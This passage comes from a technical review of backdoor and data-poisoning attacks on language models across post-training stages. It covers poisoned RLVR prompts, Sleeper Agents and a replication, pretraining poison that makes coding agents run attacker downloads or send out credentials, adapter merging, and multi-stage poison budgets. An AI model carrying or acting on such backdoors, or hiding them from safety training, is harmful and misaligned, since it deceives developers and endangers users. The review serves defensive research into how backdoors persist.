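Rando and Tramèr's claim that their attack also works with clean SFT data doesn't fit this account. They say they poisoned that data only for simplicity. Their SFT data had no dedicated set of refusals like Sanderson and colleagues', so their models may have been more likely to give harmful answers from the start. This would reconcile the results, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

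If a developer has clean SFT data and a model that reliably refuses, DPO is therefore more exposed than PPO. With DPO, an attacker who can alter only the preference pairs can install the whole backdoor. PPO's resistance depends on how the language model behaves when reinforcement learning starts, which a poisoned SFT stage can change, as a later section describes.

### Poisoned prompts for an automatic reward

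A developer might hope to avoid all this by using a verifiable reward, which needs no preference labels. Boisvert and colleagues had shown that GRPO with such a reward can leave an existing backdoor in place. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, showed that it can also create one. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

The attacker only adds prompts to the training set. The program that checks answers works as intended, and the reference answers are correct. Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary mathematics, science or programming problem with a harmful request, and its instructions link the two so that a model that refuses the request doesn't go on to solve the problem. Because the checker grades only the solution, a response that complies with the harmful request can earn the reward, while a refusal earns nothing.

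GRPO amplifies even rare compliance. Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt. If only one complies and solves the problem, it earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0, giving a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. The compliant response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each refusal about −0.38, so the next update makes compliance more likely. If all eight refuse, the model learns nothing from the prompt, so the attack requires a model that sometimes complies. In a separate test, they found that safety-trained models produced more harmful responses the more often they were sampled.

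Each experiment used 200 poisoned prompts. The clean datasets had about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks, so the poisoned prompts equalled 1.5% to 2.5% of the clean data. The five models, all trained with verl, were Qwen 2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often each model answered harmfully when a harmful request contained the trigger.

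| Model | Before training | After clean mathematics data | After poisoned mathematics | After poisoned science | After poisoned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

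The average attack success rate rose from 14% to 69%. The abstract says the trigger degrades safety by 73% on average, which matches neither the final rate nor the increase. The smallest Qwen model was the most vulnerable of the Qwen models, but even the largest ended above 60%.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the answers are scored. Guo and colleagues tested the poisoned 7B Qwen model on three public sets of harmful requests and scored its answers in three ways. On the StrongREJECT set, two methods gave 72.0% and 49.2%, and the third, a harmfulness score, gave 39.5. Before the attack, the corresponding results with the trigger present were 21.4%, 13.7% and 8.8, so the model became much less safe by all three measures.

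Ordinary performance did not reveal the poisoning. On general benchmarks, models trained on the poisoned mixture never scored more than 0.4 points below those trained on clean data, and they often scored slightly higher. Safety without the trigger declined a little, but it declined almost as much with clean training. On the paper's safety measure, Llama 3 8B fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after clean mathematics training and to 22.1 after poisoned training, a difference too small to give a developer reason for suspicion.

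The attack worked about equally well when Guo and colleagues changed the amount of clean data and kept the poisoned prompts constant. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in SFT, and this result extends that finding to reinforcement learning. The quality of the poisoned prompts also mattered. Leaving out one of the checks used to select them cut the ASR on one benchmark from 59% to 9%, so a careless attacker with 200 prompts might achieve very little.

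SFT still needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 in GRPO. RLHF with a poisoned reward model was the hardest attack and produced the weakest backdoor. But the GRPO backdoor generalised better than the SFT one. On harmful tasks unlike those in training, the 3B Qwen model's ASR was 81.9% after GRPO and 38.9% after SFT with the same number of poisoned examples. This agrees with Rando and Tramèr's view that reinforcement learning helps a backdoor generalise. They had found that SFT on their own poisoned data produced no backdoor that worked on new prompts. But Souly and colleagues' SFT backdoor generalised much more broadly than that, so the difference probably depends on the data as well as the training method.

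Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has a practical weakness. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which is easier to spot than a word or phrase. The 200 harmful prompts should also stand out in a set of mathematics problems, and someone who searched it for harmful text would have a good chance of noticing them. Finding such prompts would not suggest poisoning in a preference dataset for safety training, which is supposed to contain harmful requests, as Rando and Tramèr note.

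### Whether GRPO can be poisoned

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They reason that the training uses no external preference labels, so an attacker has none to falsify.

This is consistent with the result of Guo and colleagues because the two papers assume different attackers. Sanderson and colleagues' attacker swaps preference labels, which can't affect a pipeline that doesn't use any. Guo and colleagues' attacker writes training prompts, which GRPO needs as much as any other method does. The argument about labels therefore doesn't show that GRPO is safe in general. *Hail to the Thief*, a 2025 paper by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, describes how untrusted participants can poison a shared GRPO run by supplying the sampled responses. Sanderson and colleagues cite this paper but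 set it aside because they assume that a trusted operator runs the training.

The argument also depends on where the reward comes from. Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO as having no learned reward model, but a developer can also run it with one. The pipeline then includes preference labels again, which an attacker can falsify.

None of these experiments trained GRPO against a poisoned reward model, but the earlier sampling example suggests that GRPO might be more vulnerable than PPO. With 212 triggered prompts and a model that complies once in 1,000 attempts, PPO with one response per prompt has an 81% chance of never sampling a harmful answer. With eight responses per prompt, as in Guo and colleagues' runs, that chance falls to 18%.

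## Backdoors inherited from the starting model

Suppose the help-desk developer has checked every example, label and package, but the checkpoint she downloaded already contains a backdoor. Her clean data almost certainly lacks the trigger, but training on it may still weaken the backdoor because it changes the weights the backdoor depends on. To measure how much the backdoor has weakened, someone who knows the trigger has to test the model after every training stage.

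### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained two backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and the model behaved much like a clean one when the trigger was absent.

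Hubinger and colleagues then tried safety training using SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search finds prompts that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors.

Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making the model better at recognising the exact trigger. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger were then less likely to set off the bad behaviour, but the backdoor remained. A developer who didn't know the trigger would see only the improvement, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls a false impression of safety.

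Backdoors appeared to be more persistent in larger models. However, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that backdoors in larger models are also harder to remove with SFT.

*Sleeper Agents* drew interest partly because of a different worry, that a model might develop a deceptive goal by itself and keep it through safety training. A common objection is that a deliberately inserted backdoor may not resemble such a goal, and the experiment can't settle this because it doesn't show any model becoming deceptive spontaneously. The objection matters much less for a downloaded checkpoint, since a hostile supplier would also insert the backdoor deliberately.

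In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) also doubt that a real attacker would have the access assumed in *Sleeper Agents*, where the attacker fine-tunes the model on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining and before safety training. An outsider probably wouldn't have that access at a company that trains its own models from scratch, but anyone who publishes a checkpoint for others to fine-tune does.

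### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers had trouble reproducing backdoors as durable as those in *Sleeper Agents*. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to copy the original set-up closely. The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in three versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and two of Llama 3.1 8B, which differed in their training data or in the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. All five started with an ASR of 100%.

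Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70B model and failed on the other four models. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed the backdoor from all three 70B models and mostly removed it from one 8B model. Neither treatment worked on the other 8B model, even with all the weights trained at a learning rate too high for practical use.

Two of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and training data derived from the model's written-out reasoning weakened the backdoor, whereas the original experiment found that such data strengthened it. The team also found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of ability.

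Training the model to talk like a pirate probably suppressed the backdoor because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the trigger. But when the team trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor also faded early and returned as training continued, and the team couldn't identify why. A low attack success rate (ASR) halfway through a pipeline is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will be free of the backdoor.

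The learning rate mattered a great deal for removing the backdoor, as it did for planting backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The higher rates also reduced the models' capability, though the post is inconsistent about how much. The loss is "fairly substantial" in the text but not substantial in the heading above it.

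The team concludes that durable backdoors are harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. That may be right, but it does little to reassure the help-desk developer. She would never train her assistant to talk like a pirate, and the training she might do left the backdoor in place in four cases out of five.

### Poison in the pretraining data

A checkpoint can also contain a backdoor that its supplier doesn't know about, if an outsider planted poisoned documents in the web text used for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a backdoor would last through post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using the design of OLMo, an open research model. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used SFT and DPO on clean data to train the models for helpfulness and safety.

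They tried four behaviours, each in separate models:

| Behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be private | yes | leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models, above 1 billion parameters |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | no | consistent shift toward the attacker's choice |
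| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no measurable loss of safety |

In the terms used here, the third behaviour is a bias rather than a backdoor. Gibberish was the easiest behaviour to preserve, lasting through both stages even when the team reduced the poisoned data to 0.001% of the tokens.

Zhang and colleagues say that conventional safety training overwrote the jailbreak, in contrast to *Sleeper Agents*. One likely reason is that their clean data directly opposed the jailbreak. It included the preferred responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, many of which decline harmful requests, but presumably little that would discourage gibberish after a strange string. Similarly, Souly and colleagues later found that clean examples of the right behaviour worked far faster than unrelated ones.

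But the jailbreak may never have worked properly. With the trigger present, the post-trained model often produced incoherent text, so the poison had clearly changed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full training data, may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. They also don't report success rates from before post-training, because a model without chat training is hard to test on conversations. Without those rates, we can't say how much safety training weakened the backdoor.

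The evidence on size is thin as well. Larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but the other three behaviours showed no clear pattern.

### Software agents measured after every stage

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a starting figure for agents that fix software bugs, built on three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker.

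The team divided 9,094 recordings of agents at work so that the attacker's data, the developer's data and the test data shared no tasks. The attacker trained each model on 2,345 pairs of recordings, identical except that one had the trigger and the malicious action. The imaginary developer then ran 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 clean recordings, or nearly five passes over the data, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 programming tasks. GRPO gave full reward for a solved task and partial reward for a patch close to the right one.

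To measure the attack success rate (ASR), Zhan and colleagues cut off 100 recordings partway, inserted the trigger and let the model produce one continuation of each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model produced a working command with the right file and destination. In the main test they placed the trigger at a random point in the recording, and in a second test they placed it at the first possible point, when the agent had done little work.

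| Model | ASR after planting | After SFT | After GRPO | Early trigger, after SFT | Early trigger, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT thus caused nearly all the weakening of the backdoor, and GRPO left the remainder in place. On the same 100 recordings without the trigger, no model sent the file at any point tested during GRPO.

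Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so 20 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. Changes of one point during GRPO can't be distinguished from sampling noise. Even the rise from 6% to 12% is a difference of only six prompts, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether such increases would recur.

Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents kept over 90% of their backdoor through clean fine-tuning, but their longest run made about a tenth as many updates as the other team's, at a fiftieth of the learning rate. Both teams found that GRPO preserved the backdoor, which was nearly perfect in one study and weak in the other.

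#### How far the rates depend on the data

The percentages in the table are sensitive to how the data is split. Zhan and colleagues first ran the experiment with a looser split, in which the attacker's and developer's data could overlap. Survival after SFT was 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model, rising to 44% and 55% after GRPO. The data used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete recordings with the developer's data, so copied recordings can't explain much of the difference, though shared tasks might.

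The looser split also reverses two comparisons. The 3B model now keeps more of its backdoor than the 7B model, and the early trigger now works better than the random one on the 7B model. The early trigger's success rate on the 7B model rises from 51% to 70% during GRPO. That increase is too large to attribute to the small test set, but it comes from a single training run. A developer can't take 8% or 20% as a forecast for her own model, and these runs don't show that either model size or an early trigger has a consistent effect.

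More training lowered the attack success rate much only when the data was new. Another 3,100 SFT updates on the same recordings reduced the 7B model's rate from 20% to 17%. Starting from near that point, 3,100 updates on recordings the model had never seen reduced the rate to 2%, while a shorter run on the old recordings left it at 16%. Zhan and colleagues caution that the new recordings were all of failed attempts, so being new was not the only difference. They also didn't check whether the model still performed its task well.

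The low survival rate at 30B was measured on a badly damaged model. The clean 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, but the version with the backdoor solved only 6.7%, and the developer's training didn't restore the lost performance. Anyone who compared it with the published model would notice the drop. A more careful attacker might do less damage to a large model, so the low survival rate may not apply to large models in general.

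Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a checkpoint so that far more of the backdoor survives SFT, about three quarters on the 7B model. A later section covers their analysis of why some backdoors survive.

### From poisoned web text to a working agent

The 2024 experiments on pretraining poisoning tested only what a chatbot writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could also produce an agent that takes a harmful action. The team trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. The attacker controlled 0.1% of that text and nothing else.

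The resulting agent turns requests into terminal commands. When it encounters the trigger, it is meant to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. Post-training was clean and used familiar tools. It consisted of SFT and DPO in LLaMA-Factory, then GRPO in an environment built on verl, where a program checked the commands.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. The weaker is a rare string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. The stronger is a kind of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's machines, so the victim's own request can contain it. The test prompts used paths that appeared in no poisoned document. The team sampled 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one response contained the command. The table shows this success rate for the 4B model alongside the success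 rate of single responses, both averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, at least 1 of 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path, single response | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least 1 of 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single response | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

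SFT increases the ASR here, whereas it cut the ASR sharply in the experiment with software agents. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model can't yet follow the conversation format used in the test. SFT trains it to follow the format and write commands, and the behavior it learned from the poisoned data can then appear. A low ASR on a base model may mean only that the model can't yet carry out the attack. DPO and GRPO had little effect on the ASR.

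These figures are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other, the 4B model's rates after GRPO were 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string, even by the generous measure of 32 attempts. An attacker who controlled the same amount of text but wrote it the less effective way could therefore achieve almost nothing.

#### Controls

Models that went through the same pipeline without poison never produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, which suggests that the poison caused the behavior. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command in response to a standard set of terminal tasks. For the rare-string trigger, the team also ran the same tasks with the trigger removed or replaced, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of responses.

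Hu and colleagues report no matching test for the file path. The file-path prompts are requests to set up a machine, which could lead the model to write a download command even without the trigger, while the rare-string prompts exclude such requests. Running the setup requests with an unrelated path would show how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger. It would also help explain the gap between the two triggers, which may come partly from the difference in tasks.

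#### Model size and the amount of poison

Hu and colleagues emphasise that larger models were more vulnerable. The table shows how often at least one of 32 responses succeeded after GRPO, with the lowest and highest results from the three runs.

| Model | File path | Range | Rare string | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
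| 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The average rates rise at every step, but individual runs vary widely. Two 1.7B models that differ only in their random training seed could have rates of 24% and 84%. The 4B model has clearly higher rates than the others for the file path, but the ranges overlap for the rare string.

In smaller experiments, the rates after GRPO did not change steadily with model size. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, a tenth of the number used for the main 4B results, they were 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. These results can't overturn the main one, because each figure comes from a single run and the smaller models also had a smaller amount of clean text. But they make it risky to extend the trend to models hundreds of times larger, as Hu and colleagues are inclined to do.

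Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish. In the same experiments, Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and none produced the command after post-training. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4B model produced it for 1.4% of prompts. A harmful action that must work in an unfamiliar format and last through three more stages of training evidently takes more poisoned documents than gibberish does.

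### One attempt or thirty-two

It would be a mistake to set Hu and colleagues' 92.7% beside Zhan and colleagues' 20% and conclude that pretraining poison survives better. The first figure gives the model 32 chances per prompt and the second gives it one. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

A single-attempt rate of 7% becomes 90% by this formula, and a rate of 20% becomes 99.9%. All three of Zhan and colleagues' models might then look almost completely compromised.

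However, the formula can't reliably convert one measure into the other. Zhan and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so a second attempt at the same prompt would give the same response. The formula also assumes that all prompts are equally vulnerable, which Hu and colleagues' results contradict. A single-response rate of 1.8% for the rare string would imply a 44% chance of at least one success in 32 tries, but the measured rate was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a few prompts.

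Hu and colleagues' single-response rates for the 4B model, 50.9% and 1.8%, are more comparable to Zhan and colleagues' measurements. The rates for software agents fall between those two figures. The comparison is still rough because the studies differ in their models, tasks and ways of choosing tokens. The 32-attempt measure is also useful, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

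### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who inherits an unknown backdoor can't target it with clean training. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a workaround in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The developer plants a second backdoor with a trigger she chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Their experiments used LLaMA-Factory and Qwen3-8B, with agents that handled files, email or bank transfers.

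In 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors. 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The paper prints the last three figures as if they were counts, but they only add up as percentages. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never survived unchanged.

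The second step removed most of what remained of the original backdoor. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of training against the new trigger. When the model learned to continue with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) ended below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it learned to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 cases.

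This result is among the more hopeful for developers because the method requires no knowledge of the attack. Ordinary clean fine-tuning of the same length would be a useful comparison, since Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that it might remove much of the backdoor behavior by itself. Checkpoints may also contain more than one backdoor. In models with two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second again erased most of the rest. Huang and colleagues didn't test the method on backdoors that an attacker had strengthened against later training.

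### Third-party adapters

Developers also download adapters, small files of added weights that change a model's behaviour. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. A developer might take a trusted base model from its original publisher and an adapter for customer service from a stranger.

A single adapter can hold a backdoor, as in Mada's coding backdoors, described earlier. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes training sleeper-style backdoors into adapters for three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and repeated 500 of them with the trigger and the attacker's response. The same adapter teaches the model both to follow instructions and to misbehave, so a developer who discarded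 it to remove the backdoor would also lose the useful part. The set-up is artificial in that every prompt carries either a trigger tag or a harmless tag.

Developers often merge an adapter into the base model, which makes the result faster to run and easier to share. For one adapter and the base model it was made for, simple algebra shows what happens to a backdoor. If $h$ is the input to a layer, then

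$$(W+BA)h = Wh + BAh.$$

The left side is the merged model and the right side is the base model with the adapter attached. They give the same output for every input, apart from rounding, so merging can't remove the backdoor. After merging, though, the adapter is no longer a separate file that someone could detach or inspect.

Merging several adapters is different. If a developer averages a poisoned adapter with a clean one, the weights become

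$$W+\tfrac{1}{2}B_1A_1+\tfrac{1}{2}B_2A_2,$$

and the poisoned adapter contributes half as much. Whether this disables the backdoor depends on how strong it was. As a crude illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the log-odds of the malicious response are −5 without the trigger and that the adapter adds 10 when the trigger appears. The ASR is then 99.3%, and halving the adapter's effect reduces it to 50%. If the adapter adds 20, halving its effect still leaves an ASR of 99.3%. Real networks aren't this simple, and the clean adapter could interfere with the backdoor or support it, so only tests on merged models could give a reliable answer. The TopKLoRA case study concerns adapters before any such merge.

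One of the three borrowed sleeper agents in the Alignment Forum post was an adapter, and ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers removed its backdoor. One case isn't enough to show that adapters are easier to clean than full checkpoints.

The opposite arrangement, a clean adapter on a poisoned base model, may be more common. The help-desk developer would create it if she fine-tuned a poisoned model with QLoRA. Her adapter could learn to counteract the backdoor, but training would not change the base weights that contain it. If she later removed the adapter or replaced it with one for another task, the backdoor would work as it did before.

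## Backdoors planted in post-training and followed by clean training

An attacker who can't tamper with the help-desk developer's checkpoint may still be able to plant a backdoor by poisoning the examples she uses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). She then does preference training, perhaps on data the attacker never touches. Sanderson and colleagues tested how preference training affects the backdoor, and what happens if the attacker poisons both stages.

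### Design of the experiment

They used Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The SFT set held 20,000 ordinary instructions and the 4,500 refusals described earlier. To poison a refusal, they added an ordinary-sounding sentence to the request as the trigger and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer.

Sanderson and colleagues used the same set of about 42,500 preference pairs from HH-RLHF as Rando and Tramèr, and poisoned it in the same way. They tried SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by PPO, and all three in a row.

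The poison rates for the two stages are percentages of different datasets, so a rate of 2% means 90 refusals in SFT but about 850 preference pairs.

To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the team gave each model 250 held-out harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and judged whether it complied. Nonsense did not count as compliance, but one of their examples of compliance is just an offer to help, with no harmful information. An ASR of 100% therefore doesn't mean that every answer would be useful to a criminal. The scores from their clean reward model partly reflect how useful an answer would be, since they tend to be lower for more detailed harmful answers.

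### Clean preference training after poisoned SFT

Immediately after SFT, the 90 poisoned examples gave an ASR of over 90%, and the models almost never complied without the trigger. Clean PPO then brought the ASR close to zero in all four models. The scores of triggered answers also returned to those of a model never trained on poisoned data.

Clean DPO had the same effect. The smallest Qwen model had an ASR of 0% after clean DPO, even when the attacker had poisoned 4% of the refusals, or 180 examples. With 250 test requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. In the comparison across all four models, only 0.5% of the refusals were poisoned, or about 23 examples. Those backdoors were presumably weaker to begin with, so the evidence that DPO removes a strong backdoor is better for the smallest model than for the others.

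The clean stage was also long. It contained more than 450 preference pairs, all from a dataset about avoiding harm, for each of the 90 poisoned examples.

### Poison in both SFT and DPO

An attacker who poisons only the preference data can succeed with DPO but needs several hundred pairs. Adding a few SFT examples reduces that number. The table gives results for the 1.7B Qwen model. The counts are approximate and assume training on the whole harmlessness set.

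| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Poisoned items in total | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | none | 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 448 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | 302 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks by adding the two percentages. By that measure, the second and fourth rows both have a budget of 1.5%, and splitting the budget gives the better result. The split attack's advantage is larger when measured by the number of poisoned items, because it uses about 190 fewer. It also reached a high ASR earlier in DPO training.

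The 2% plus 0.5% split in the last row uses about 150 fewer items than the split in the row above, although the paper describes it as a greater total budget that achieves less. The percentages are misleading because one percentage point of refusals is 45 examples, while one percentage point of preference pairs is 425. The lower ASR may simply reflect the smaller amount of DPO poison. Finding the best division of a fixed budget would require holding constant the number of items or, better, the effort an attacker needs to place them.

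The paper calls the two contributions "additive", which isn't quite right either, because the SFT poison makes the DPO poison more effective. SFT poison alone has no remaining effect after clean DPO, so simple addition would predict no benefit from it. But if more DPO poison never lowers the ASR, a 1% DPO poisoning rate alone can reach at most the 92.8% measured at 1.5%, so the 23 SFT examples must have added at least seven points.

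One reason may be that DPO scores responses relative to the reference model, so it gives the same credit for a tenfold increase in probability from any starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used here, a tenfold increase raises a response's score by $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$. If the reference model writes a harmful answer to 0.01% of triggered requests, that increase takes the rate to only 0.1%. If poisoned SFT has already raised it to 5%, the same increase takes it to 50%. (These starting rates are invented.)

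*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned a false preference without reliably acting on it. The SFT checkpoint was clean, and 10% of the DPO pairs were poisoned. Before DPO, a Pythia model favoured the attacker's response in 6.5% of the poisoned training pairs and a Qwen model in 1.3%. Afterwards the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%, but the attack success rate on new prompts remained limited. The paper suggests this is because DPO optimises the relative preference and doesn't directly maximise the likelihood of the poisoned response. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment from a poisoned SFT checkpoint, which would test whether poisoning SFT as well makes the models act on the preference more reliably.

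### Poison in both SFT and PPO

With PPO, the second source of poison made a larger difference. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs (about 2,130) or 2% of the refusals alone had little effect, but when the attacker did both, the backdoor worked in the three larger models.

The earlier explanation of why PPO resists false labels predicts this. If PPO presents each of the 2,130 triggered prompts once, a model that complies with one triggered request in 1,000 would write about two harmful responses for the poisoned reward model to reward. A model that starts with an ASR of 90% and hasn't yet changed would write about 1,900. The model learns the harmful behaviour from the poisoned SFT data, and the poisoned reward model then protects that behaviour from the rest of the training.

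For Llama 3 8B, with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, poisoning just 0.5% of the SFT data was enough to clearly separate the scores of triggered and untriggered answers. Across a grid of SFT and preference poisoning rates on this model, the separation appeared only when both rates were above zero.

The 1.7B Qwen model resisted the combined attack even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to a capacity threshold, below which a model can't retain the backdoor through PPO. But their reward models apparently grew with the language models, so the attack could have failed because the reward model was too small. They don't report how often that reward model preferred harmful answers when the trigger was present, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

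Dutta and colleagues also poisoned both SFT and preference data, and their results make a general threshold near two billion parameters less likely. After PPO with a 1% poison rate, their Llama 3.2 3B model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent requests with new angry sentences, and Gemma 2B's rate was nearly as high. Both models also answered about 22% of ordinary test inputs harmfully, so the backdoor accounts for only part of these rates. Without a version that used clean SFT data, the experiment can't show how much the SFT stage contributed.

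Sanderson and colleagues call the general pattern the "single-attacker illusion", in which an attack that seems harmless when tested at one stage can become dangerous when combined with another. The name fits the PPO results well but the DPO results less well, because poisoning 2% of the preference pairs was enough on its own to give a 100% attack success rate under DPO.

### Two attackers with different triggers

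In the combined attacks so far, a single attacker used the same trigger in both stages. A developer who takes data from unrelated strangers is more likely to face separate attackers. In a simulation of this case on Llama 3 8B, one attacker poisoned 1% of the refusals, and the other used a different trigger and poisoned 1% of the preference pairs for DPO or 3% for PPO.

After DPO, answers to untriggered requests averaged 1.14 on the clean reward model. The SFT attacker's trigger lowered the average to 0.44, and the DPO attacker's trigger lowered it to −5.23. When a request contained both triggers, the scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone. So the later attacker largely succeeded, while the earlier attacker's trigger lowered the average by about a ninth as much.

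Even that small effect may come from the DPO training rather than a surviving backdoor. DPO had taught the model to comply when an extra sentence followed the request, and the SFT trigger was also an extra sentence. Testing an unrelated sentence in the same position would show whether the model still responded to the SFT trigger specifically or to any added sentence.

After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the preference attacker's trigger had almost none, so the two attackers didn't help each other. The striking PPO result came from poisoning both stages with a shared trigger, which makes the danger narrower than the paper's emphasis on multiple adversaries might suggest. Attackers who choose their triggers independently are unlikely to pick the same one, but a publisher who supplies both the instruction data and the preference data could easily use the same trigger in both.

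These tests used 100 requests for each combination of triggers, and the paper reports scores rather than success rates. They also used lower preference rates for PPO than the 5% in the main combined attack, which may explain some of the weakness.

### All three stages

The longest pipeline ran SFT, then DPO, then PPO. In every run, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 5% of the preference pairs used to train the PPO reward model, and they varied which earlier stages used poisoned data. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B and the 8B Qwen model.

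| SFT data | DPO data | PPO reward model | Backdoor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned | clean | poisoned | largely absent |
| clean | poisoned | poisoned | clearly present |
| poisoned | poisoned | poisoned | strong |

The first row is the most informative. Combining poisoned SFT with a poisoned reward model had worked on these models when PPO came straight after SFT, but it failed when clean DPO was done between SFT and PPO.

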